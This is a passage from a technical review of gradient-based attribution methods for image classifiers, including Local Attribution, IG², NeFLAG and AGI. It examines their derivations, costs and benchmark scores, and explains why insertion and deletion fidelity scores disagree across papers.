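A constant limit for all pixels would remove the problem. Zhu and colleagues tried one, but it scored worse than the proportional limit on all four networks, with lower insertion scores and higher deletion scores. However, the insertion test may favour the proportional limit. The test adds pixels to a starting image, which Zhu and colleagues describe as typically all black or all white. If the image is black, adding a black pixel doesn't change it, so ranking black pixels last doesn't lower a map's score, even if the network relies on them. Repeating the comparison with a white or blurred starting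 image would show whether the proportional limit still scores better.

The formula also assumes pixel values are never negative. Many ImageNet networks subtract the average colour from their inputs, which makes dark pixels negative and gives average-coloured pixels a value near zero. On such inputs, the formula would withhold credit from average-coloured pixels instead of black ones. Zhu and colleagues don't specify which values they used.

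### From random points to attack steps

LA defines a pixel's importance by how much it contributes to the expected change in the loss L within the local space. Let x̃ be a random point at which each pixel is within εᵢ/2 of its original value. To first order,

L(x̃) − L(x) ≈ ∇L(x) · (x̃ − x)

Random points are spread evenly around the image, so the average of x̃ − x is zero. The average change in the loss is therefore also zero, and random sampling alone assigns no attribution to any pixel. A second-order term could help, but Zhu and colleagues consider MFABA's way of estimating it impractical with random samples.

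They therefore take one attack step from each random point x̃ to a new point x̂. The step changes each pixel by εᵢ/2, so x̂ stays within the full limit. The change in the loss is now

L(x̂) − L(x) ≈ ∇L(x) · (x̃ − x) + ∇L(x̃) · (x̂ − x̃)

The first term still averages to zero. Splitting the second by pixel gives the attribution:

LAᵢ(x) = E[ (x̂ᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂L(x̃)/∂x̃ᵢ ]

E is the average over the sampled points. For an untargeted attack, the step is (εᵢ/2) · sgn(∂L/∂x̃ᵢ), so each sample contributes

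(xᵢ / 2s) · |∂L(x̃)/∂x̃ᵢ|

This is the absolute gradient multiplied by the pixel's brightness. Without the targeted attacks, LA would be a saliency map weighted by brightness and averaged over nearby points.

The published algorithm replaces the random points with points that it chooses by attack:

1. Start at the original image, with zero credit for every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
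3. Multiply each pixel's step by its gradient, and add the product to its credit.
4. Go back to the original image and move every pixel by εᵢ/2 in the direction of the sign of its gradient. The result is the next point.
5. Repeat items 2 to 4 until there have been N rounds.
6. Do the same for each of several target classes, with steps that lower the target's loss.

Each step starts from the original image, so the steps don't accumulate and the attack can't drift away from it. Zhu and colleagues reason that a pixel whose gradient changes sign between rounds is sensitive and should be explored further, while the others can stay as they are.

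This shortcut weakens the derivation because the untargeted attack's points are chosen to increase the loss. They therefore aren't spread evenly around the image, and the term that averaged to zero no longer does. If no gradient changes sign from one round to the next, the attack produces the same point again, and the remaining rounds repeat the same calculation.

Staying within the limit doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same, and the algorithm doesn't check whether it does. If every pixel is mid-grey, with a value of 0.5, and s = 20, each sampled point shifts every pixel by 0.0125, or about three brightness levels. Over the 150,000 values of a colour image, this is a distance of about 4.8. Wang and colleagues' search found adversarial examples for a standard ImageNet network at an average distance of 0.548, about a ninth as far. Many of LA's untargeted points are therefore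 probably out-of-distribution by its developers' definition.

### Why LA uses both kinds of attack

The loss here is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of class y. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class i is p_y − 1 if i is y, and pᵢ otherwise. The gradient with respect to the pixels is the sum of the logit gradients, weighted by these derivatives. Suppose the network gives "koala" a probability of 0.9, "polecat" 0.08 and "toilet tissue" 0.0001.

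| Attack | Weight of "koala" | Weight of "polecat" | Weight of "toilet tissue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | −0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| Toward "polecat" | 0.9 | −0.92 | 0.0001 |
| Toward "toilet tissue" | 0.9 | 0.08 | −0.9999 |

The untargeted attack gives the "toilet tissue" logit almost no weight, while an attack toward that class gives it a weight close to 1. Zhu and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are needed to recover information about unlikely classes. LA chooses its targets in descending order of probability, so it always includes the most probable competing class, which AGI's random draw usually misses.

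Recovering this information doesn't necessarily improve fidelity. In Wang and Wang's formula, the probability of "koala" hardly depends on the logit of an unlikely rival class, so a small weight may be correct.

The printed pseudocode for the targeted attacks probably contains an error. The attribution formula calculates credit from the loss of the original class, as AGI does with the original class's probability. The pseudocode instead uses the target's loss for both the step and the credit, then subtracts the result. Every targeted step would then lower a pixel's credit in proportion to its influence. With 20 targeted attacks for each untargeted one, the most influential pixels would probably rank last, and such a ranking could hardly produce the high insertion scores below.

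### Scores against eleven methods

Zhu and colleagues tested LA and eleven other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table lists scores for LA and seven of the others, with the insertion score followed by the deletion score in each cell.

| Method | InceptionV3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.109 / 0.045 | 0.058 / 0.028 | 0.045 / 0.022 | 0.324 / 0.263 |
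| SmoothGrad | 0.187 / 0.037 | 0.124 / 0.023 | 0.127 / 0.017 | 0.464 / 0.163 |
| BIG | 0.205 / 0.094 | 0.122 / 0.072 | 0.083 / 0.056 | 0.369 / 0.263 |
| Saliency map | 0.312 / 0.102 | 0.134 / 0.085 | 0.097 / 0.064 | 0.303 / 0.244 |
| MFABA | 0.323 / 0.099 | 0.146 / 0.083 | 0.114 / 0.061 | 0.281 / 0.429 |
| AGI | 0.404 / 0.087 | 0.415 / 0.062 | 0.329 / 0.054 | 0.521 / 0.245 |
| AttEXplore | 0.443 / 0.081 | 0.324 / 0.055 | 0.299 / 0.044 | 0.407 / 0.251 |
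| LA | 0.544 / 0.074 | 0.520 / 0.049 | 0.421 / 0.043 | 0.671 / 0.233 |

LA has the best insertion score on every network, 23% to 29% above the runner-up. It also beats AGI and AttEXplore on deletion on all four networks. SmoothGrad has much better deletion scores than LA, but its insertion scores are so low that LA is still well ahead when we subtract deletion from insertion.

The paper reports an average improvement of 38.21% in insertion, which matches the average of LA's gains over AGI (29%) and AttEXplore (47%). These scores come from a corrected version of the scoring code. With the original code, LA's lead is smaller, and AttEXplore is slightly ahead on VGG16.

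A second sample of 1,000 images gave a similar result on three networks, with LA leading the next-best method by 0.083 to 0.108. The published MaxViT-T scores for this sample are identical to the VGG16 scores for every method, so they are almost certainly a copying error.

Zhu and colleagues give insertion more weight than deletion, because deletion removes the important pixels first and soon produces images that no longer keep the prediction, which they define as out-of-distribution. But insertion starts from an image with none of the original pixels, so the early part of its curve is also out-of-distribution by their definition.

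The results don't show that staying close to the image caused the improvement, because LA also differs from AGI in how it chooses targets and in weighting credit by brightness. A useful control would be the absolute gradient at the original image multiplied by pixel brightness, which needs only one gradient evaluation.

### Gradient evaluations and what they buy

LA takes about (s + 1) × N steps per image, according to the complexity analysis in the paper's appendix. The main experiments used s = 20, with N = 20 on three networks and N = 30 on MaxViT-T. If each step needs one gradient, as in the pseudocode, LA takes 420 gradient evaluations per image on the first three networks and 630 on MaxViT-T. If each targeted step needs one gradient for the target class and another for the original class, as in the attribution formula, it takes 820 and 1,230.

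Even 420 evaluations are about twice as many as AttEXplore uses and at least 38 times as many as MFABA usually uses, although ABE's comparison of methods lists efficient computation among LA's advantages. As with AGI, a graphics card can run the attacks in parallel.

The number s appears in this count because it sets the size of the local space and the pseudocode also uses it as the number of target classes. Zhu and colleagues also report setting the size of the local space to "1 pixel", which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 5%.

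This double role complicates the paper's test of s on InceptionV3. The insertion score rose until s = 10 and then fell, while the deletion score got steadily worse. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, raising s shrank the local space and added target classes at the same time, so we can't tell which change affected the scores. By the same count, s = 10 needs only 220 gradient evaluations, so the main experiments used almost twice as much computation as the setting with the best insertion score.

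Running more rounds led to the same trade-off as adding computation did in AGI and AttEXplore. On InceptionV3, the insertion score rose with the number of rounds, N, and began to level off, but the deletion score, which should be low, rose too.

Untargeted attacks had higher insertion scores than targeted attacks on all four networks, and deletion scores were similar. With N = 20, the untargeted attack takes 20 gradient evaluations, while the 20 targeted attacks take at least 400, more than 95% of the computation. In discussing this test, Zhu and colleagues don't say how much the targeted attacks add to the untargeted one.

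## IG² and negative flux aggregation: other ways to replace the baseline

AGI and Local Attribution both rely on attacks toward a list of wrong classes. Two other methods avoid a hand-picked baseline without such a list. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changes the image until its features inside the network resemble those of a photograph from another class. Zhuo and Ge work at Zhejiang University and Peng Cheng Laboratory. Negative Flux Aggregation (NeFLAG) adds up gradients at points around the image where the class score is lower. It comes from Wayne State University, and three of its five developers, Xin Li, Deng Pan and Dongxiao Zhu, also developed AGI. Neither team developed MFABA, AttEXplore or Local Attribution. One overlapping group developed those three methods and ran most of the tests of them described above.

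### Building the IG² path

IG² (Iterative Gradient path Integrated Gradients) needs a reference r, which is a real photograph from a class other than the predicted one. Let φ(x) be the features in the network's penultimate layer. Starting from the image, IG² repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the squared distance ‖φ(x) − φ(r)‖² with respect to the pixels of the current image.
2. Divide g by its length, so that every step covers the same distance.
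3. Move the image by η against g, which brings its features closer to the reference's, and store the result.

The last stored image becomes the baseline. It is an altered version of the explained photograph, not the reference itself, so its pixels still line up with the original. IG² then adds up the gradients of the predicted class's score f along the stored path. If xⱼ is the image after j steps and gⱼ the gradient from item 1 at that image, the credit of pixel i is

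IG²ᵢ(x) = Σⱼ ∂f(xⱼ)/∂xᵢ × η · (gⱼ)ᵢ / ‖gⱼ‖

Each term multiplies two gradients, hence the name. A pixel receives credit when changing it to bring the features closer to the reference also lowers the class score.

Like IG², AGI uses one gradient to set the step and another to assign credit. But IG² steps toward a photograph instead of a class, and it changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so pixels that hardly affect the features hardly change. IG² also continues after the predicted class changes, with no limit on the distance from the original image. On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge used 500 steps of length 1,024, on pixel values from 0 to 255. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, each step changes the values by about two brightness levels on average. If all 500 steps went in the same direction, the change would be nearly 1,000 levels, far outside the valid range.

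Zhuo and Ge argue that the baseline stays close to real images because its features match those of a real photograph. That doesn't follow, since two images can have similar features without looking alike.

Zhuo and Ge's experiment with handwritten digits is more convincing. They explained a 5 using a 3, a 6 and a 9 as references, and IG² highlighted the empty places where extra strokes would turn the 5 into each of the other digits. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't highlight those places because of baseline blindness. When Zhuo and Ge filled them in, the network's prediction changed to the reference's digit each time. They didn't test the koala's tree trunk this directly, although the digit test covers only one handwritten 5.

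### Which axioms IG² keeps

Zhuo and Ge claim that IG² satisfies four axioms: completeness, implementation invariance, symmetry and "dummy", which requires zero credit for any pixel that the network ignores. The dummy axiom holds because the gradient of f with respect to such a pixel is always zero.

Completeness holds for the exact integral, relative to whichever baseline the path reaches. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) make this point in *FRInGe* about their own method, which changes the image to try to make all classes equally likely. If the path ends before the classes are equally likely, the map is still complete, but it explains a smaller change than intended.

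IG² approximates its path integral with a sum, and the resulting attributions can fail to add up to the change in output. Zhuo and Ge give the example f = max(x₁, x₂ − 1), with input (3, 3) and reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit. The IG² path lowers x₁ from 3 to 2, then lowers the two variables in turn until it reaches (0, 1). The output falls by 3 along this path. But at the start of every step, the gradient is 1 for the variable about to move, so the formula credits x₁ with 3 and x₂ with 2, a total of 5. Smaller steps don't help, because the path keeps crossing the line where x₁ = x₂ − 1. The trapezoid rule that MFABA uses would give 2 and 1, which add up to the correct total of 3.

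Zhuo and Ge weaken the implementation invariance and symmetry axioms by defining them in terms of the penultimate layer instead of the output. Suppose two networks both output a + b, the image is (1, 1) and the reference is (1, 0).

| Features in the penultimate layer | Baseline reached | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, a + b | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two features, a and b | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

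The networks return the same output for every input but get different maps. In the second network, a and b also get unequal credit, although they have the same value in the image and the same effect on the output. Replacing φ with the output layer would restore the original axioms.

### IG² on ImageNet

Zhuo and Ge tested IG² on InceptionV3 with a version of the insertion and deletion scores. They also used outlines drawn by people to measure how well each map separates the object's pixels from the rest. On this measure, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The times were measured on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti card.

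| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Separation | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.467 | 0.209 | 0.482 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.476 | 0.205 | 0.536 | 8.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, photographs as baselines | 0.557 | 0.116 | 0.666 | 8.34 |
| IG² | 0.656 | 0.115 | 0.805 | 108.2 |

IG² has by far the best insertion score, but integrating gradients along straight lines from photographs of other classes gives an equally good deletion score in a thirteenth of the time.

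The table includes neither AGI nor BIG. Zhuo and Ge describe IG² as the first path method whose path and baseline both depend on the network, but AGI already had both properties in 2021.

Each step takes two gradients, and Zhuo and Ge average the maps over about 10 references, so an image needs about 2 × 500 × 10 = 10,000 gradient evaluations. AGI needs at most 800. On the same network and a similar card, the GTX 1080, AGI takes 15 seconds per image, about a seventh of IG²'s time. IG² doesn't save any computation by dropping the list of wrong classes, because it needs several references instead of several targets. Unlike AGI, it also needs a collection of labelled photographs.

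Two of Zhuo and Ge's experiments bear on questions that the tests of AGI left open. They compared references from the network's closest alternative classes with references from random other classes. The choice mattered little on average, with close alternatives scoring 0.641 on insertion and 0.109 on deletion, against 0.656 and 0.115 for random classes. It mattered more for some kinds of image. On insertion, close alternatives scored higher when the photograph contained a distracting second object (0.901 against 0.876), and random classes scored higher when the object stood alone (0.568 against 0.537).

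The other experiment bears on the dispute between Pan and Wang over curved and straight paths. Zhuo and Ge compared the IG² path with a straight line on wafer maps, which are pictures of defects on silicon wafers, using the same kind of baseline for both. The curved path was better on insertion (0.898 against 0.842) and slightly better on deletion (0.036 against 0.041). This supports the curved path, but wafer maps are small, simple images with nine classes, and Zhuo and Ge didn't repeat the test on ImageNet.

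### An outside test of IG² and AGI

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares IG² with AGI on ImageNet. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score. The last column is for the paper's own method, which starts from a black image and adds the photograph's large-scale structure before its fine detail.

| Network | Integrated Gradients | AGI | IG² | Spectral Integrated Gradients |
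|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.182 | 0.342 |
| VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.226 | 0.305 | 0.374 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.217 | 0.257 | 0.378 |

IG² beats AGI on all three networks, but the spectral method beats both with a black baseline and 200 gradient evaluations. At least on this measure, changing the path helped more than replacing the baseline.

The settings were far from the published ones. AGI used 10 wrong classes and 15 steps, or at most 300 gradient evaluations. IG² used 201 steps of length 0.02, or 402 evaluations per reference. If step length is defined as in Zhuo and Ge's algorithm, the whole path was at most about 4 long, which is about the length of one of their own steps on pixel values from 0 to 1. The test is therefore weak evidence about how IG² performs with the long path they recommend.

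IG² and AGI did badly on a dataset of 102 flower species. On ResNet18, they scored 0.019 and 0.014, close to what a random ranking of the pixels would get, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.177. The paper used the same settings for every dataset, whereas Zhuo and Ge chose a new step size for each of their datasets, so poor tuning may partly explain the low scores.

Martino and Tschiatschek tested ten existing methods, including IG² and AGI, on six ImageNet networks. Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred copy of the image, scored best of the ten on insertion and deletion. They caution that they also used blurring to remove pixels when computing the scores, which may favour this method.

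### Divergence and flux

Li and colleagues see no guarantee that any path method follows the right paths to an image. AGI, for example, follows 20 of the countless possible ones. With NeFLAG, they wanted to account for every direction around the image at once.

The gradient of the class score at each possible image can be pictured as an arrow pointing in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The flux through a surface measures how strongly these arrows point out through it, with outward arrows counted as positive, inward arrows as negative and arrows along the surface as zero. The divergence at a point is the net flux out of a tiny closed surface around that point, divided by the volume inside.

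Li and colleagues treat the total divergence in a region around the image as the accumulated gradient there. Computing it directly would require second derivatives at many points. The divergence theorem provides a cheaper way, because the total divergence inside a region V equals the total flux through its surface S:

∫_V (∇ · F) dV = ∮_S (F · n) dS

F is the gradient of the class score, and n is an arrow of length 1 pointing straight out of the surface. The right-hand side needs only ordinary gradients. To get a value for each pixel, Li and colleagues multiply F and n pixel by pixel (⊙) without adding up the products. They also keep only S⁻, the part of the surface where the flux is negative:

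w = ∫_{S⁻} (F ⊙ n) dS

Where the flux is negative, moving further from the image lowers the class score. Such moves lead toward the decision boundary, so Li and colleagues consider them more informative than moves that increase the network's confidence.

The theorem doesn't justify this last formula, because the theorem applies to the whole surface and NeFLAG discards part of it. The theorem also requires a gradient that changes smoothly, which Li and colleagues assume is true close enough to the image. But in any region where the gradient of a ReLU network's logit has no jumps, the gradient is constant, so the total flux is zero and w is proportional to the squared gradient, apart from a minus sign. For the network 2a + 3b, NeFLAG's formula credits the pixels in the ratio 4:9, although Li and colleagues say it recovers the weights, which are in the ratio 2:3.

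### Finding points on the surface

The surface is a sphere of radius ε around the image x. NeFLAG can't integrate over all of it, so it looks for a few points with negative flux:

1. Pick a random point x̃ on the sphere.
2. Compute the gradient F(x̃) of the class score there.
3. Replace x̃ with x − ε · sgn(F(x̃)), and return to item 2 if necessary, for at most 20 rounds.
4. Compute the gradient at the final point, multiply it pixel by pixel by x − x̃, and add the result to the map.
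5. Start again from a new random point until there are n points.

Item 3 is the signed-gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, applied to lower the class score. NeFLAG therefore runs n short untargeted attacks, and each attacked image acts as a baseline, although it isn't called one. Wang and colleagues also compare the search for these points to AGI's in their survey.

Without the sign function, item 3 would place x̃ on the sphere, on the side opposite the gradient. Li and colleagues offer a proof that repeating this version leads to a local minimum of the score on the sphere. The proof assumes that the gradient at x̃ already points almost straight back at the image, which is what the repetition is supposed to achieve. They added the sign function to spread the points more evenly, but it also moves them much further from the image. With ε = 0.1, every value in the image changes by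 0.1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is a distance of about 39, which is nearly 400 times the stated radius and about 70 times the average distance of BIG's adversarial examples for a standard ImageNet network. Most of NeFLAG's points therefore probably lie well beyond the boundary, which makes it hard to call the resulting map local.

### What 1, 10 and 20 points buy

Li and colleagues tested NeFLAG on 5,000 ImageNet images in the comparison with AGI and Integrated Gradients described earlier. Each table cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score. Each point took an average of 1.7 to 1.9 rounds, or about three gradient evaluations including the final one.

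| Method | Gradient evaluations | VGG19 | ResNet152 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 100 | 0.223 / 0.071 | 0.332 / 0.132 | 0.375 / 0.122 |
| AGI | up to 800 | 0.401 / 0.040 | 0.480 / 0.068 | 0.480 / 0.059 |
| NeFLAG, 1 point | about 3 | 0.416 / 0.034 | 0.485 / 0.055 | 0.544 / 0.048 |
| NeFLAG, 10 points | about 30 | 0.521 / 0.052 | 0.568 / 0.076 | 0.618 / 0.066 |
| NeFLAG, 20 points | about 60 | 0.535 / 0.059 | 0.578 / 0.081 | 0.625 / 0.068 |

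With 20 points, NeFLAG's insertion score is 0.098 to 0.145 higher than AGI's, using less than a tenth of AGI's maximum computation. The two methods share developers, so there is little reason to suspect that AGI ran with poor settings. Li and colleagues report no running times and didn't test BIG.

Adding points raises the insertion score but worsens the deletion score, as adding attacks did for AGI. Most of the benefit comes early, and going from 10 points to 20 improves insertion minus deletion by at most 0.007 on any of the three networks.

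The result for a single point is less reliable than it looks. Li and colleagues also tried radii of 0.05 and 0.2, and at both, one point had a worse deletion score than AGI on all three networks. At 0.1, the radius used in the table, one point's insertion and deletion scores are both lower than at the other two radii on all three networks. A change in radius shouldn't produce such a dip, so this run may have differed in some other way. One point still has a better insertion score than AGI at every radius, and 10 or 20 points give similar scores at all three radii.

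To gain speed, NeFLAG gives up completeness. Each point contributes a one-step estimate of the fall in the class score, based on the gradient at the far end of a long step, and the estimate may be far from the true fall. NeFLAG also can't explain why the network chose one particular class over another. AGI can show why the network chose "koala" over "polecat", and IG² can do so with a photograph of a polecat, but NeFLAG's steps only lower the score for "koala", whichever class replaces it.

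## Why fidelity scores from different papers disagree

Each comparison so far comes from a single test, in which one team scored all the methods. Scores from different papers can't be compared in the same way, even though most of these tests report insertion scores on the same few ImageNet networks. The table shows why, using insertion scores on InceptionV3 from Pan and colleagues' paper on AGI and from three later papers by Zhu and colleagues, on MFABA, AttEXplore and Local Attribution (LA).

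| Method | AGI paper | MFABA paper | AttEXplore paper | LA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0.561 | 0.463 | 0.424 | 0.404 |
| Saliency map | 0.537 | 0.279 | 0.397 | 0.312 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.109 |
| BIG | – | 0.484 | 0.356 | 0.205 |
| MFABA | – | 0.541 | – | 0.323 |
| AttEXplore | – | – | 0.473 | 0.443 |

AGI scores better than the saliency map in every column, but comparing the saliency map's score from the first column with AGI's from the third would make the saliency map look far better. The ranking of the methods also changes between columns. BIG scores better than AGI in the MFABA paper but much worse in the next two, and Integrated Gradients beats the saliency map only in the MFABA paper.

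AttEXplore's advantage over AGI also reversed. In the AttEXplore paper, it beat AGI on InceptionV3, ResNet-50 and VGG16. In the LA paper, it lost to AGI on ResNet-50, VGG16 and MaxViT-T, three of the four networks tested. The LA paper's appendix repeats enough of the older tests to identify most of the causes of these reversals.

### Ranking the colour channels separately

A gradient-based method can give each of a pixel's three colour values its own attribution. While testing LA, Zhu and colleagues found that the published scoring code for RISE, BIG, AGI and MFABA ranked each colour channel's values separately. They argue that the test should treat all input values alike, so they rank the values of all three channels together.

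An insertion test can rank whole pixels or individual color channels, and the choice changes the picture halfway through the test. Suppose pixel A has attributions of 0.9 for red, 0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, and pixel B has 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. Ranking pixels by their total attribution puts all of pixel A and none of pixel B in the halfway picture, while ranking the channels separately puts in A's red and green and B's red.

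| Ranking | Values in place halfway |
|---|---|
| Each channel separately | Red and green of A, blue of B |
| All values together | Red and green of A, red of B |
| Whole pixels, by total attribution | Red, green and blue of A |

The last ranking is also reasonable, because it fits the ordinary meaning of "pixel" better than Zhu and colleagues' correction, which can give the network a pixel's red value without its green value. A map with only one value per pixel gets essentially the same score under all three rankings.

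Zhu and colleagues scored the methods with both separate and single rankings, then repeated the comparison on a second sample of 1,000 images. These are the insertion scores on InceptionV3:

| Method | First sample, separate | First sample, single | Second sample, separate | Second sample, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0.572 | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.299 |
| Saliency map | 0.533 | 0.312 | 0.397 | 0.070 |
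| Integrated Gradients | 0.321 | 0.109 | 0.226 | 0.079 |
| BIG | 0.484 | 0.205 | 0.357 | 0.158 |
| MFABA | 0.538 | 0.323 | 0.396 | 0.228 |
| AttEXplore | 0.619 | 0.443 | 0.463 | 0.307 |
| LA | 0.646 | 0.544 | 0.496 | 0.416 |

The correction lowers every score, but by very different amounts. In the first sample, LA's score falls by 16%, AGI's by 29% and Integrated Gradients' by 66%. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the differences. One possible reason is that separate rankings add equal amounts of red, green and blue, which keeps the colours of the partial picture roughly natural, while a single ranking can start with mostly one colour.

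The next table shows AttEXplore's insertion score minus AGI's. The last cell is empty because of the copying error in the published MaxViT-T scores.

| Network | First sample, separate | First sample, single | Second sample, separate | Second sample, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.003 | −0.091 | 0.024 | −0.072 |
| VGG16 | 0.045 | −0.029 | 0.053 | −0.022 |
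| MaxViT-T | −0.030 | −0.114 | −0.019 | – |

On ResNet-50 and VGG16, the correction alone puts AGI ahead in both samples. On MaxViT-T, which the AttEXplore paper didn't include, AGI is ahead with either ranking.

The correction also changes the deletion results. With separate rankings, AttEXplore has better deletion scores than LA on all four networks in the first sample, but with a single ranking, LA has better scores on all four. Both of LA's advantages over AttEXplore therefore depend partly on a scoring rule that the LA paper introduced.

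The group that found the error seems to have gone back to the old code. Two months later, their paper on AttEXplore++ reported AGI insertion scores of 0.4230 on InceptionV3, 0.3792 on ResNet-50 and 0.6079 on MaxViT-T. These match the second sample's uncorrected scores to four decimal places, so the comparisons in that paper probably contain the error.

### Different images and different settings

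Changing the images affects scores about as much as correcting the ranking. With separate rankings, AGI's score on InceptionV3 was 0.572 on the first sample and 0.423 on the second. Chance can't explain this difference, because the averages of two random samples of 1,000 would rarely differ by more than 0.03, even if the scores of individual images had a standard deviation of 0.3. Scores on MaxViT-T hardly changed (AGI went from 0.645 to 0.608, and SmoothGrad from 0.642 to 0.643), so the second sample isn't simply harder. It may contain more images that the older networks classify with low confidence, or Zhu and colleagues may have prepared the images differently.

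The two samples and two rankings account for most of AGI's scores in the first table. Pan and colleagues' 0.561 is close to the first sample's 0.572. In the AttEXplore paper, Zhu and colleagues reported 0.424, almost the same as the second sample's 0.423. On three networks, their scores for AGI, the saliency map, Integrated Gradients and BIG are all within 0.003 of the second sample's uncorrected scores, so the two tests probably used the same images.

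AGI's score of 0.463 in the MFABA paper has a different cause. On three networks, that paper's scores for Integrated Gradients, BIG and the smooth variant of MFABA are within 0.002 of the first sample's uncorrected scores, so both sets of scores almost certainly came from the same images and scoring code. But AGI and the saliency map scored far lower in the MFABA paper, so their attribution maps must have been different.

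AGI's scores may differ because the attack settings did. In the MFABA paper, Zhu and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 50 steps for every method, while Pan and colleagues used a step size of 0.05 and at most 20 steps. A saliency map has no attack settings, but it can keep or drop the sign of each gradient. A pixel with a large negative gradient ranks last in a signed map and near the top in an unsigned one. A change in how signs were handled might also explain the saliency map's score of 0.070 in the second sample, which is 0.158 behind MFABA. In the other three columns of that table, the two methods are within 0.011 of each other.

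AttEXplore's settings also changed. Its uncorrected scores in the second sample are within 0.002 of those it originally got when the noise setting ε was 16 instead of 48. But the weaker noise lowers its scores too little to explain its deficit of 0.091 on ResNet-50.

Processing a map after computing it can also affect the score. Before displaying a map, Pan and colleagues raise values below the 80th percentile to the 80th percentile and lower values above the 99th to the 99th. If someone scored a map after this step, four fifths of the pixels would tie for last place, and the test would insert them in an arbitrary order. Pan and colleagues describe the step as a way to improve the display, so they probably computed their scores without it.

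### The starting image and the scale of the score

Some papers start the insertion test with a blank image and others with a blurred one. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) proves that either choice makes the test miss the importance of some pixels. If a pixel has the same value in the photograph and the starting image, inserting it changes nothing, so it can't improve the score however important it is. A test that starts with a black image misses black pixels, and one that starts with a blurred image misses flat areas such as clear sky, which blurring barely changes. Starting with a black image therefore favors LA and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, since neither gives black pixels any credit.

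In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) compared two kinds of starting image, using VGG16 on 500 photographs. Switching from a uniform image to a blurred copy of each photograph raised the insertion score from 0.487 to 0.628 for one of their methods and from 0.682 to 0.888 for another. They also made new maps for each starting image, so the change in scoring may not account for the whole increase.

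The score also depends on the formula. In the invented cat example from the first section, map 1 gives the probabilities 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 as the four pixels appear, and several reasonable formulas give different scores for these probabilities.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Area under the curve, adding one pixel at a time | 0.75 |
| Area under the curve, adding two pixels at a time | 0.70 |
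| Average of the five probabilities | 0.70 |
| Average divided by the full image's probability | 0.78 |

The first three scores also depend on the network's confidence. If a less confident network gave probabilities half as high, the scores would also be half as high, even though the map ranked the pixels just as well. Dividing the scores by the full image's probability removes this effect.

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) uses a similar correction but scores logits instead of probabilities, because the probability of one class depends on the logits of all the others. The resulting scores needn't lie between 0 and 1, so they aren't comparable with the ones quoted here. They can also change when the network's prediction doesn't. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the prediction the same, but it would raise the value at a point from 5/10 (0.5) to 15/20 (0.75).

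Differences between networks are also hard to interpret. In the corrected LA test, Integrated Gradients has an insertion score of 0.324 on MaxViT-T and 0.109 on InceptionV3, but its deletion score is also much higher on MaxViT-T (0.263 against 0.045). This is probably because MaxViT-T keeps its prediction with more pixels missing, whichever pixels they are.

### What half-erased images measure

Standardizing all these choices would make scores comparable, but the test would still use images unlike any in the network's training data. If the probability drops when a group of pixels is removed, the cause may be the loss of information the network used, or it may be the hole itself, an effect researchers call missingness bias.

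The adversarial effect that Pan and colleagues warn about makes the deletion score especially hard to interpret. Zhang and McMillan's results for Integrated Gradients fit this concern. They compared eleven existing methods on two networks, using ImageNet and a dataset of bird photographs, and Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score in all four tests.

Scattered maps could produce this pattern even if they ranked the pixels badly, since removing scattered pixels quickly ruins a photograph and showing only scattered pixels reveals little of it. Scoring a random ranking would show how much of the result comes from scatter alone, but none of the papers on AGI, MFABA, AttEXplore or LA reports such a score. Besides Zhang and McMillan's tests, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites 2023 work by Nielsen and colleagues in which methods that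 did well on one of the two scores did poorly on the other.

The insertion test also uses half-erased images. Zhu and colleagues point out that inserting the most important pixels first is equivalent to deleting the least important first. If both procedures fill missing pixels the same way, they produce the same images in reverse order.

### Optimising the insertion score directly

Zhang and McMillan looked for maps with the highest possible insertion scores, to see whether a map could score well without reflecting how the network made its original decision. They first posted the study in September 2025. Their search method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), covers part of a photograph with an adjustable mask. The mask α has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 shows the photograph x and 0 shows a plain fill R. To hide a fraction q of the n pixels, EQO minimises

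−y_t(α ⊙ x + (1 − α) ⊙ R) + β · | Σₚ αₚ − (1 − q) · n |

y_t is the logit of the predicted class, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and p runs over the pixels. The first term rewards masks that give that class a high logit. The second penalises masks that show too much or too little of the photograph, and β sets the size of this penalty.

EQO makes five masks, which hide 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the image. Each mask must keep showing what the previous one showed. EQO optimises each mask for 100 steps and fills the hidden area with a new random colour at every step, so that the masks don't depend on one background. The attribution map is the average of the five masks.

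On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO reached insertion scores of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50. The best of the eleven existing methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. EQO's maps, however, consisted of small fragments scattered over the image.

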